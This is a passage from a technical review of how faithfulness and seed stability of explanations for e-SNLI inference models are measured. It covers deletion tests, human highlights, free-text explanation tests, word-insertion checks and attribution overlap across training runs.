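Each method ranks first on the test that matches it, and input marginalisation moves from last to first when the test changes. Pham and colleagues argue that comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same bias. This may have contributed to LIME's lead in ERASER, since LIME usually works by deleting words. But a match doesn't guarantee a good score, as occlusion also hides words and was close to random in Atanasova and colleagues' masking test.

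Input marginalisation also has a weakness whichever test is used, because it tends to give low scores to words that BERT can confidently predict from context. In one contradiction pair, people prepare "hot air balloons" in the premise and cars in the hypothesis. When "hot" is missing, BERT gives it a probability of 0.9997, so the method mostly replaces "hot" with "hot". If BERT gives the original word a probability of $q$, the average output can differ from the original output by at most $1 - q$, before the conversion to logits. The score for "hot" therefore stays near zero for almost any classifier. On e-SNLI, BERT's top prediction is the original word 59% of the time.

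Leave-one-out also agreed better with human highlights. In a third test, Pham and colleagues retrained the classifier without the top-ranked words, but they did this only on film reviews, where they found no evidence that replacement was better. On e-SNLI, accuracy falls from 90.92% by 4.92 points when one word is deleted and by 4.86 points when one word is replaced. Making the altered sentence more natural therefore makes little difference when only one word is missing.

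### Human highlights under the same tests

The tests work on any set of words, including a human highlight. Carton and colleagues applied them to the highlights in six datasets, with models ranging from logistic regression to RoBERTa. For RoBERTa on e-SNLI, sufficiency on their reversed scale was 0.77, so the model lost an average of 0.23 in probability when given only the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5 across the six datasets and was highest on e-SNLI, so RoBERTa kept much of its confidence even without any of the words that people considered essential.

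In one extreme case, a man "sits" in the premise and is "laying" down in the hypothesis. Highlighting those two words gave a comprehensiveness of 0.999 but a sufficiency of only 0.002, so they were necessary for RoBERTa's prediction but not enough by themselves. Carton and colleagues say that the model failed to learn the expected opposition between the words. But "sits" and "laying" without a subject are also a strange input, and nothing indicates that they describe the same man.

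RoBERTa's accuracy on e-SNLI fell significantly when Carton and colleagues tested it on the highlights alone. When they also trained it on highlights alone, its accuracy rose above that of the model trained and tested on full sentences. They take such gains as a hopeful sign for training models on explanations, but the gain on e-SNLI may come from the annotation rules. Neutral highlights never contain a premise word, and the researchers kept the separator between the sentences, so an empty premise reveals that the label is neutral. Repeating the test on only entailment and contradiction pairs would show how much of the gain remains.

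Another of their tests removes random words from the highlight and measures how quickly sufficiency and comprehensiveness worsen. This can distinguish two imagined models that the six attribution methods could not: run B, which needs a clue from each sentence, and run C, which adds up the clues separately. If the highlight loses one of its two clues, deleting the remaining clue from the input still lowers run B's output from 1 to 0, so its comprehensiveness stays at 1, while run C's comprehensiveness falls to 0.5. Keeping only the remaining clue gives an output of 0 for run B and 0.5 for run C. For a model that combines words, sufficiency should therefore worsen quickly and comprehensiveness slowly.

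Carton and colleagues found roughly this pattern on e-SNLI, which is some evidence that RoBERTa combines the highlighted words instead of counting them separately. But it could be combining words within a phrase such as "holds a stick", so the result doesn't establish that the model compares the two sentences.

### The effect of the remaining context

Kamp and colleagues (2025) tested whether sufficiency measures how informative a highlight is to a model. They used BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo, with three seeds each, on six datasets. If a low sufficiency score means an informative highlight, models should learn more from highlights with low scores.

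BERT's average sufficiency on e-SNLI was very different from the other three models', although the highlights were the same. Across all tasks, BERT's scores were mostly positive and ModernBERT's mostly negative. A negative score means the model was more confident in the correct label when it saw only the highlight.

The researchers then measured learning in two ways. First, they trained each model to identify the highlighted tokens and compared its F1 with the F1 from labelling every token "not highlighted", the more common label. Second, they trained the models to predict the sentence label while pushing their attention weights towards the highlighted tokens, and compared the F1 with that of ordinary training. The table gives each comparison for e-SNLI as a ratio, where 1 means no improvement.

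| | BERT | ModernBERT | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying highlighted tokens | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Predicting the label | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

All four models learned to find the highlighted words to some extent, but guiding their attention towards those words did not improve their answers. On other datasets this guidance sometimes helped, most clearly for BERT on arguments about unfamiliar topics. Across the datasets, sufficiency did not reliably predict how well a model learned to find the highlighted words or how much guiding its attention helped.

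Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency measures the effect of the remaining context and rename it "contextual impact". Their conclusion fits the formula because the two inputs differ only in the words outside the highlight. A score near zero means those words made little difference overall, which may be because the highlight was informative or because the model was equally unsure with both inputs.

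Their other evidence for the new reading is weaker. They found that pairs with very high scores tended to have correct predictions, and took this as a sign of how highlight and context interact. But they calculate the score by subtracting probabilities of the correct label, so some of this pattern follows from the arithmetic. With two labels, a score above 0.5 is possible only if the full input gave the correct label a probability above 0.5, which means the prediction was right, and a score below −0.5 is possible only if the prediction was wrong. They observed these same thresholds for BERT on a two-label task. They also did not include e-SNLI in that part of the analysis.

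### Inputs unlike the training data

A model fine-tuned on whole sentences was probably never trained on an input like "holds a stick" followed by "empty-handed", so its confidence may fall because the input is strange rather than because important words are missing. The risk grows with the number of deletions. Pham and colleagues found that LIME's samples, which lack about half the words, lowered accuracy on e-SNLI by 25.74 points, five times as much as deleting one word.

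Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think that the usual form of this objection needs a stronger argument. For a particular trained model, the output clearly changed because the words were replaced. They question what a reader can learn from that change, since readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. They imagine a classifier trained on single-word inputs. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, which never appeared in the classifier's training. The classifier's response to that token depends largely on its pretraining and the random seed, and every explanation would depend on that response.

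One reply is to remove words in the least disruptive way. Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT models on SNLI and removed random tokens in five ways. Using a mask token and blocking the model's attention to the removed tokens preserved accuracy best, but only by up to 1.61 points over the next method. Kamp and colleagues found that the choice made little difference to sufficiency. Scores from deletion and masking had a correlation of 0.94 across tasks for BERT and 0.83 for Pythia. The choice did matter for one of the larger models that Basu and Chakraborty tested.

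The more thorough reply is to make the model familiar with shortened inputs during training. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of each training example, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. The table gives SNLI scores, in percentage points, for BERT with ordinary training and with the shortened copies added.

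| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, with copies | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |

Random search tries many random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score. With ordinary training, it almost always found a few words that preserved the model's full confidence, even though some tests allowed only one or two tokens. This was harder after the new training, which supports the view that strange inputs make good scores too easy to get. LIME stayed ahead of Integrated Gradients, but its lead on sufficiency shrank from 24 points to 6.

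However, the new training produces a different model, so it cannot show whether an explanation of run 8, the DistilBERT model in the study of six methods, was faithful. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* raises this problem for tests that delete the top words and retrain the model, and adds that retraining can underestimate faithfulness when other words carry the same information. Hase and colleagues avoid a mismatch by using one model for both the task and the test, but this helps only researchers who can choose how to train the model from the start.

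### When deletion changes the correct label

Deleting words can also change the correct label, which would complicate the test even if the model handled fragments perfectly. Without "holds a stick", the stick pair is neutral, because an adult dressed in black may well be empty-handed, so the model should become less confident in "contradiction". The effect depends on the original label and on which sentence loses the words. The table gives the usual results, which follow from the definitions of the labels.

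| Original label | Key words deleted from the premise | Key words deleted from the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Becomes neutral | Often stays entailment |
| Contradiction | Becomes neutral | Becomes neutral or entailment |
| Neutral | Stays neutral | Often becomes entailment |

In the neutral pair about advertisements, deleting "for beer" from the hypothesis leaves "A man poses in front of an ad", which the premise entails. A competent model's confidence in "neutral" should fall sharply, so "for beer" gets a high comprehensiveness score. Deleting "advertisement" from the premise leaves the pair neutral, so that word gets a low score even if the model used it. The test therefore favours hypothesis words on neutral pairs, as the annotation rule does. On entailment pairs it tends to favour premise words, because deleting words from the hypothesis usually leaves a weaker statement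 that the premise still entails.

Sufficiency has a different bias. Most fragments of a sentence pair neither support nor contradict each other, so "neutral" is usually the correct label for a fragment. Almost any explanation of a neutral pair can therefore look sufficient, while an explanation of an entailment has to keep everything that supports the hypothesis.

Comprehensiveness can still be a good test of faithfulness on a single pair, because faithfulness concerns the model's behaviour, whatever the correct label. If deleting "holds a stick" changes the prediction, the model used those words, even if a person would change the label too. But this does not make scores comparable between labels, and the tests can still miss words like "advertisement", which a model can use without their removal changing the answer.

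Few papers report results by label. Atanasova et al., DeYoung et al. and Pham et al. average their main e-SNLI scores over all three labels, and Hase et al. do the same for SNLI. Carton et al. report RoBERTa's results for each label. On e-SNLI, they found that sufficiency differed significantly between labels but comprehensiveness was fairly even, although entailment highlights are more than twice as long as neutral ones. Their model had also learned a strong bias towards "neutral".

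To correct for such a bias, they compare each score with the model's output on an empty input. Leaving aside their limits at 0 and 1, the corrected sufficiency is

$$\frac{m(r)_j - m(\varnothing)_j}{m(x)_j - m(\varnothing)_j}.$$

In an invented example, a model gives "neutral" a probability of 0.90 on a full pair, 0.85 on the highlight alone and 0.80 on an empty input. The highlight loses only 0.05, but its corrected score is 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. If we assume the model gives "contradiction" 0.05 on an empty input, the stick pair's highlight loses 0.15 but has a corrected score of 0.75/0.90 = 0.83. The correction reverses the order of the two highlights. It accounts for the model's default answer, but not for cases where deleting only some of the words changes the correct label.

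The changed labels also weaken the best reply to the objection about unfamiliar inputs. Hase and colleagues use accuracy on shortened inputs to measure how familiar those inputs are, and their training improved that accuracy by up to 22.9 points on SNLI. But in both training and testing, they keep the original label even when the remaining words no longer justify it. If only "empty-handed" is left of the stick pair, the model is still trained to answer "contradiction", which is run A's shortcut. Relabelling the shortened pairs would avoid this, but somebody would have to judge a large number of fragments, many of which barely make sense.

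## Testing explanations that models write

Deletion tests only work when an explanation consists of words from the input. A written explanation also states how those words are related, and that statement can't be deleted because it isn't in the input. A model can learn to write convincing statements like this without using them to make its predictions, so researchers have had to find other tests.

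### Predicting first or explaining first

Camburu and colleagues built two kinds of model. In predict then explain, a classifier chooses the label, and a decoder writes an explanation whose first word is that label. In explain then predict, one network writes an explanation from the two sentences without receiving a label, and a separate network chooses the label from the explanation alone. The researchers graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand.

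| Design | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.01% | – |
| Predict then explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain then predict | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explain then predict, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

Adding explanations barely reduced accuracy when the label came first, but reduced it by more than two points when the explanation came first. The order is not the only reason the explanations in the last two rows are better. Camburu and colleagues chose the settings of the predict-then-explain model by its label accuracy, and those of the other two models by how well they predicted human explanations. Attention, which lets the decoder draw on individual input words, accounts for another 14 points in the explanation score.

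A wrong label could still come with an explanation that fit it. For the pair about three hooded men facing a camera, the predict-then-explain model failed to account for "facing the camera", predicted "neutral" and gave an explanation that would have been correct without that detail.

### Why Camburu and colleagues dropped BLEU

BLEU, which measures shared word sequences, could not replace grading by hand. The predict-then-explain model scored 22.40 against two human explanations, close to the 22.51 scored by a third human explanation, but roughly two thirds of the model's explanations were wrong. The model with attention scored 27.58, well above the human score, but more than a third of its explanations were wrong. A trained model probably learns the most common phrasing, which overlaps with other explanations more than one person's wording does.

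Camburu and colleagues concluded that BLEU was unreliable here and relied on human grading. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) also leaves BLEU out, partly because a sentence pair can have many valid explanations. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on misinformation, still uses it to compare its model's score of 32.70 on e-SNLI with the 2018 model's 22.4. Human explanations score 22.51, so the higher score is weak evidence of better reasoning.

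### Labels that leak through the wording

Camburu and colleagues' classifier reached 96.83% accuracy from the human explanations alone, and Wiegreffe and colleagues got 97.67% when they repeated the test with T5. T5 got about 91% from the two sentences alone, so the explanations predicted the label better than the sentence pairs did.

Much of this probably comes from stock phrases. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) cites a list of templates that covers 97.4% of the training explanations. For example, "X is the same as Y" is a template for entailment. A classifier that recognises the template can predict the label without using X or Y.

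This weakens the main argument for explaining first. Camburu and colleagues thought that a correct label from such a model deserved more trust, because the label depends on the explanation. Kumar and Talukdar object that the first network has to choose a label before it can write an explanation for that label. The form of the explanation can then pass the label to the second network. Suppose that run A, the imagined model that relies only on "empty-handed", wrote the explanation "An adult cannot be dressed in black and empty-handed." The second network could read "cannot" and correctly answer "contradiction". The answer would depend on the explanation, but the stated reason would be nonsense and neither network would have used it to choose a label.

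Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, distinguish causal from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if the prediction depends on it, and explanatorily faithful if it describes how the model reached the prediction. Having the model write its explanation before its prediction makes the explanation causally faithful to some degree, but does not guarantee that it is explanatorily faithful.

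Leakage also makes it hard to measure how useful an explanation is. Adding human explanations to the sentences raised T5's accuracy by 7.77 points, but adding T5's own explanations lowered it by 0.86 points. A human explanation leaks the correct label, while a model's explanation leaks its guess, which is wrong about one time in ten. The same problem affects *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025), where explanations from four language models raised accuracy on e-SNLI by 8 to 19 points and human ones raised it by 29. The human explanations may have been better, or they may only have signalled the label more clearly.

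### Do explanations make the labels easier to learn?

Final accuracy also hides how quickly a model learns to use an explanation. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, measured this with description length, the number of bits needed to send a dataset's labels to someone who already has the inputs. The sender and receiver train identical models on the labels sent so far. The more confidently the model predicts the next label, the fewer bits that label costs:

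$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log_2 p_n(y_n \mid x_n)$$

Here $p_n$ is the probability from the model trained on the earlier labels. A label with a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.95 costs 0.07. Without a model, each of three equally likely labels costs 1.58 bits, so 10,000 labels cost about 15,800. If adding explanations to the input lowers the total, they help. (To save computation, Perez and colleagues retrained the models only after each block of labels.)

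On 10,000 e-SNLI pairs, highlights and written explanations both greatly reduced the description length, and highlights reduced it more. Models trained on the full dataset can predict 97% of the labels from the explanations alone, but description length also counts the mistakes a model makes early in training, and a model needs some training to make use of free text.

Highlights leak the label too, since a highlight with no premise words usually means "neutral". Perez and colleagues partly controlled for this by testing the pattern of highlighting with all the words hidden. Showing the highlighted words as well shortened the description much further, while showing the unhighlighted words instead shortened it only a little. The highlighted words therefore carry useful information beyond the annotation rule. These results concern what a model could learn from the explanations, and a model may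 still predict labels in some other way.

### Checking whether a model uses its explanation

Kumar and Talukdar designed NILE to make that question testable. Three copies of the language model GPT-2 each write an explanation for one label, whether or not it is the right one. A RoBERTa model then reads the sentences with each explanation and scores the three labels. RoBERTa could still bypass the content of the explanations by recognising the entailment explanation from its form and then predicting from the sentences alone whether the pair is an entailment. To prevent this, Kumar and Talukdar added training examples in which the explanations have the right form but come from unrelated pairs, and trained RoBERTa to score these explanations lower.

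They tested NILE with and without these extra examples. The table gives label accuracy for the version that scores each explanation separately.

| Input to RoBERTa | With extra examples | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences and explanations | 91.3% | 91.6% |
| Sentences only | 33.8% | 33.8% |
| Explanations only | 46.1% | 69.4% |
| Sentences with explanations from other pairs | 35.3% | 88.1% |

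Removing the explanations reduces both models to chance, but the design guarantees this because the three labels then have identical inputs. When only the explanations are kept, the model without the extra examples looks more faithful, since it needs the sentences less. It looks less faithful in the last row, where Kumar and Talukdar replaced each explanation with a random one for the same label. It still got 88.1% right, so it had mostly used the form of the explanations and not their content. NILE fell to chance, as it should when none of the explanations is about the pair. NILE's training targeted this reliance on form, and Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that it may have learned other shortcuts.

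Human grading would not have revealed the difference. Five annotators judged the explanations for the first 100 test pairs, and on average they found 82.4 of NILE's correct. The average was 81.4 for a system that chose the label from the sentences and then attached the matching explanation, so its predictions could not have depended on the explanations.

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested a T5 model that produces the label and the explanation together. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the input embeddings. If the same process produces both outputs, both should break down at about the same noise level, and they did. They also used gradients to find the tokens that mattered most for the label, masked those tokens and retrained the model. This made its explanations worse than masking random tokens did, and masking the tokens that mattered most for the explanation likewise made its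 label predictions worse.

Wiegreffe and colleagues describe these conditions as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They are fairly easy to meet. Heavy noise reduced T5's output to gibberish, which would damage both its labels and its explanations even if the two were unrelated. Run A would need "empty-handed" both to choose its label and to write a plausible explanation, even if that explanation gave the stick as the reason.

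### Inserting a word

In their counterfactual test, Atanasova and colleagues check whether a model's explanation omits something that changed the prediction. They insert a word or short phrase into the input and run the model again. If the prediction changes and the new explanation does not mention the insertion, they count the explanation as unfaithful.

In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a man "in a black suit, white shirt and black bowtie" playing an instrument with his symphony. The hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model predicts "neutral" and generates the explanation "Not all men are tall." The researchers then change the hypothesis to "A tall person in a blue suit." The model now predicts "contradiction", which is reasonable, since the suit is black. But its explanation is "A man is not a tall person." This explanation fails the test because it does not mention "blue",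 the only word added. It would also give a reader a false idea of what the model had learned about men.

Atanasova and colleagues ran the test on four T5 models, inserting random adjectives and adverbs as well as text from a second model trained to change the prediction. On e-SNLI, they found an insertion that changed the prediction for 61% to 67% of pairs, and one that the explanation also failed to mention for 31% to 37%. These figures don't estimate how often explanations are unfaithful in general, because the search tried only four positions with four candidates at each, and a longer search would probably find more failures. An explanation that passes the test may also be unfaithful in some other way.

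Failures can be misleading too. "Blue" might have changed the prediction by making the model rely more on "tall", in which case the explanation would be partly right. Atanasova and colleagues expect such cases to be rare but did not test this.

Their other test turns the explanation into a new sentence pair. One model labelled a pair neutral because "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers made "People are talking" the premise and "They are having a chat" the hypothesis, and the model labelled this new pair "entailment", contradicting its explanation. The test works only for explanations that fit a template and contain full sentences, about 40% to 45% of those on e-SNLI. Roughly one in five of these explanations failed the test.

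### Explanations that mention everything

A model could pass the insertion test every time by repeating the whole input as its explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore also count insertions that don't change the prediction, which a good explanation should usually leave out. Their phi-CCT score is the correlation between whether an insertion changed the prediction and whether the explanation mentioned it. Repeating the whole input doesn't improve this score, because the explanation then mentions every insertion, whether or not it changed the prediction.

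Suppose 50 of 1,000 insertions change a model's prediction. When prompted for concise explanations, the model mentions 25 of those 50 insertions and 95 of the other 950. When prompted for detailed explanations, it mentions 45 of the 50 and 475 of the 950.

| Measure | Concise | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Important insertions mentioned | 50% | 90% |
| Unimportant insertions mentioned | 10% | 50% |
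| phi-CCT | 0.27 | 0.17 |

The original test uses only the first row and gives the detailed explanations a higher score. The correlation gives the concise ones a higher score, even though the gap between the two rates is 40 points for both styles, because few insertions matter and needless mentions therefore far outnumber useful ones. Siegel and colleagues found this effect in real models and proposed another measure, F-AUROC. F-AUROC plots the two rates for each prompt and takes the area under the outline of the points, which ranges from 0.5 for no information to 1. In this example, each style alone would score 0.70, and a model that can produce both would score 0.78.

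### Asking language models for highlights

Large language models can also list the input words behind their answers, so these lists can be compared directly with the output of attribution methods. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) made this comparison on 300 e-SNLI test pairs in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*. They told each model to list as many words as the human highlight contained, and took the same number from each attribution profile.

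The faithfulness results before fine-tuning meant little. The three open models had accuracies of only 31% to 38%, and the two Llama models predicted "entailment" for more than 80% of pairs. For Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, masking every word in the input changed none of the predictions, so no explanation could have passed the faithfulness test.

After fine-tuning, the differences were clear. This table shows how often masking the selected words changed the prediction.

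| Words masked | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed by the model | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| Top words by Vanilla Gradient | 50% | 47% | 45% |
| Top words by Gradient × Input | 41% | 46% | 46% |
| Random words | 27% | 27% | 28% |
| Human highlight | 50% | 50% | 51% |

For two of the models, masking the words they listed had less effect than masking random words, partly because the models sometimes listed too few words, or words that were not in the input, which left fewer to mask. The human highlights did at least as well as every method, but masking them often changes the correct label too.

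Fine-tuning also had opposite effects on the two kinds of explanation. For Llama-3-8B, the F1 between the words the model listed and the human highlights fell from 43 to 30, while the F1 for Gradient × Input rose from 45 to 49. The model got better at labeling pairs but not at explaining its labels. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest agreement, with an F1 of 53 from a prompt alone, but Fayyaz and colleagues had no attribution scores or faithfulness results for it.

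### Larger models and training for faithfulness

Siegel and colleagues tested explanations written by 75 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They used 20,000 insertions on each of three datasets, including e-SNLI. Within each model family, larger models wrote more faithful explanations, and faithfulness rose with model accuracy on every faithfulness measure they used.

Large models still failed on individual pairs. Qwen2.5-72B first labelled "An older man is outdoors" neutral, with the explanation that a man sweeping the ground near a building could be inside. Changing "the building" in the premise to "the greyish building" raised the probability of entailment from 0.2% to 93.8%. The new explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, with no mention of "greyish". This is plausible, and without the earlier run there would have been no reason to doubt it.

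The trend with size may level off. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour. The explanations helped for every model tested, correcting 11% to 37% of the wrong predictions. The benefit grew with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among proprietary ones. Siegel and colleagues add that their own tasks give an accurate model little incentive to conceal its reasoning, because the true reason for its answer is usually one that people would accept.

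Researchers can also train models to give faithful explanations. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning on e-SNLI and a dataset about social situations. They rewarded a model for mentioning an inserted word exactly when the word had changed its answer. When the inserted words were random, phi-CCT rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3 8B. The improvement carried over to new datasets, but only weakly or not at all to a different kind of insertion, such as a hint that the user's teacher favours one answer.

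Half the insertions in this study changed the answer, but such insertions were rare in the study by Siegel and colleagues, so the two studies' scores are not comparable. Before training, Cheah and colleagues recorded which words mattered, and they did not update this record. They warn that the scores may have risen partly because the model's decisions moved towards the record, not only because its explanations became more honest.

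*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) put explanations in the prompt alongside worked examples from six datasets, including e-SNLI. Explanations often improved accuracy on the classification tasks. Choosing the examples with the most faithful explanations brought only small average gains, and which examples those were often depended on which of two faithfulness measures was used.

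### Is e-SNLI a reliable benchmark?

In *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations*, Abzianidze (2023) argues that e-SNLI "fails to serve as a reliable benchmark for explainable NLI". Abzianidze's main complaint is that no automatic score works for its written explanations, because they vary too much. For example, the longest explanation of a development pair has, on average, twice as many tokens as the shortest. Researchers therefore grade 50 to 100 explanations by hand, which is slow, unrepresentative and hard to repeat. Abzianidze accepts that software can score highlights reliably, but does not regard them as explanations, because they leave out how the words are related.

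With about 80 graded explanations, a score of 64% has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 10 points, so even the advantage of attention in Camburu and colleagues' results is uncertain. When Kumar and Talukdar rebuilt the explain-then-predict model with newer components, their annotators judged 92% of its explanations correct, but it is unclear how much of the rise from 64% came from the model and how much from differences between graders.

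Abzianidze would replace free text with proofs from a logic program. To prove a contradiction, the program searches for a situation in which both sentences are true. For the stick pair, an adult would have to hold a stick and be empty-handed. If every attempt fails, the contradiction is proved, and the record of the failed attempts is an explanation that software can check step by step. But the program would first need the fact that holding a stick rules out being empty-handed, which is what the human annotator wrote. Abzianidze expects proofs for at least 20,000 pairs, out of more than a million in existing datasets. These would probably be the pairs that depend least on everyday knowledge.

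Defenders of e-SNLI can also reply that the charge applies to one use of the data, scoring a model's text against human text. Word insertion and NILE's swapped explanations need no human reference at scoring time, and software can run them on thousands of pairs. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) uses formal logic to check free-text explanations, so a logic-based test can still work with ordinary language. The missing relations are a limit of attribution methods as much as of the highlights.

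## How much attributions change with the seed

The tests so far use a single trained model. Several studies have measured how much attribution profiles change across fine-tuning runs with different seeds, but nearly all used tasks other than natural language inference.

### What the seed changes

The fine-tuning seed controls the new layers' starting weights, the order of the training data and dropout. The new layers contain less than 1% of DistilBERT's weights, but differences in their starting weights can spread because training adjusts the whole network.

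Two other sources of randomness are easy to confuse with the fine-tuning seed. Pretraining has its own seed, and two models pretrained from different seeds differ in all their weights before fine-tuning begins. Some explanation methods, including LIME and most versions of SHAP, hide random sets of tokens, so their scores can change between runs on the same model and input. The gradient methods that Kamp and colleagues used give the same scores every time for the same model and input.

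The fine-tuning seed controls the random starting weights, the data order and dropout, and few studies separate their effects. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) does so for neural networks. Changing the starting weights made explanations less stable than changing the data order or dropout did. The result may not carry over to a fine-tuned DistilBERT, where only the new layers start from random weights.

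Freezing part of the network can also help locate the source of the variation. In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025) trained CamemBERT to tell French news articles from opinion pieces, training either all the weights or only the classification layers. Explanations were much more stable when only the classification layers were trained. For one 51-word text, the top seven words from each of 100 runs included only 10 different words in total with the encoder frozen, but most of the words in the text with full fine-tuning. Much of the variation therefore seems to arise as training changes the encoder, even if the new layers' starting weights trigger those changes.

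### Three measures of stability

Kamp and colleagues measured stability on e-SNLI by the average difference between scores, which was about 0.006 across their ten runs. Most other studies use one of three measures that don't depend on the scale of the scores.

The first is the overlap, or Jaccard index, between the top 25% of tokens in two profiles. Two random rankings of a long input would have an overlap of about one seventh. The second measure, Spearman's rank correlation, uses all the tokens. If $d_i$ is the difference between token $i$'s ranks in the two profiles and there are $n$ tokens without ties, then

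$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The third is the correlation with the mean explanation. A researcher leaves out one run, averages the profiles of the others, and calculates the Pearson correlation between that average and the left-out profile. The researcher repeats this for every run and averages the correlations.

Suppose that three runs, D, E and F, give these scores to eight words of the stick pair:

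| Run | adult | dressed | black | holds | stick | walking | away | empty-handed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| F | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The top quarter is two words. D and E both have "empty-handed" and "stick", so their overlap is 1. F has "walking" instead of "stick", so its overlap with either of the others is one third. By rank correlation, however, D is closer to F (0.71) than to E (0.57), because D and E rank the five unimportant words differently, even though they have the same top three.

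Each run's correlation with the mean of the other two is 0.84 for D, 0.89 for E and 0.63 for F, an average of 0.78. F gives the premise little weight, but its correlation is still fairly high because all three runs give "empty-handed" their highest score. One high-scoring word can therefore keep the correlation high even when the runs disagree about the other words.

Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert prefer this third measure to one they had used before, the signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the variance between words in the mean profile by the average variance between runs. Suppose two runs score a pair of words (1, 2) and (3, 4), so both rank the second word higher. If the scores were (1, 4) and (3, 2) instead, the runs would rank the words in opposite orders. But each word's mean and variance are the same in both cases, so the ratio is too. Correlation distinguishes the two cases, but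 it ignores any constant added to all the scores in a profile, so Bogaert and colleagues recommend also plotting the spread of each word's scores.

### DistilBERT and BERT with two starting points

Zafar and colleagues measured top-25% overlap for BERT, RoBERTa and their distilled versions. For each encoder and dataset, they trained two models that differed only in the starting weights of the new layers. The tasks in the four datasets were to judge the sentiment of financial headlines, film-review sentences and full film reviews, and to identify a person's profession from a biography. None involved natural language inference. The two models agreed on 88% to 98% of labels, and the researchers compared explanations only where the labels matched.

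These are the overlaps for Integrated Gradients:

| Dataset | DistilBERT | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Financial headlines | 68% | 46% |
| Film-review sentences | 71% | 53% |
| Full film reviews | 82% | 65% |
| Biographies | 73% | 49% |

An overlap of 71% means that the two models share about 83% of their top words, and an overlap of 53% means that they share about 69%. The overlap is much lower than these averages for some sentences. For example, two models rated a film positive from a sentence that called it "a deftly wrought suspense yarn". One model's top six tokens included "substance", "rather" and "coloring", while the other's included "heart", "suspense" and the two pieces of "deftly". They shared only "at" and "yarn", for an overlap of 20%.

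DistilBERT was more stable than BERT for all four explanation methods on all four datasets. This is encouraging for e-SNLI research that uses DistilBERT, but the cause is unclear. Zafar and colleagues froze each encoder either completely or except for its last two layers, choosing whichever setting worked better, and they do not report which setting each model used. If DistilBERT's encoder was completely frozen more often than BERT's, that alone could explain the difference. Kamp and colleagues appear to have trained all of DistilBERT, which would probably make its explanations less stable than in Zafar and colleagues' experiments.

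Zafar and colleagues also computed gradient scores slightly differently from ferret. They combined the values for each token with the L2 norm, while ferret adds them up. The overlaps in the table may therefore be a poor guide to how stable ferret's gradient scores are.

*On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (Wu and Ong, 2021) also compared two starting points and found only a limited effect, which was larger for longer sentences. But Zafar and colleagues found the highest overlap for the longest texts when they used Integrated Gradients with BERT and DistilBERT. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert point out that Wu and Ong did not check whether their two models were equally accurate or gave the same labels. Both studies used only two models per comparison, so neither can show how much stability varies between pairs of runs.

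### Overlap with an untrained classifier

Some of the overlap between two runs is unrelated to the task. Zafar and colleagues kept a trained model's encoder but replaced its classification layers with random ones. The resulting model's predictions were mostly poor, but its explanations often resembled the trained model's. The table averages the overlaps over the four datasets. SmoothGrad, one of the methods, averages gradients over several noisy copies of the input.

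| Method | DistilBERT: two trained | DistilBERT: trained and untrained | BERT: two trained | BERT: trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradient | 77% | 72% | 69% | 67% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 65% | 63% | 58% |
| Integrated Gradients | 74% | 58% | 53% | 42% |
| Kernel SHAP | 70% | 20% | 65% | 24% |

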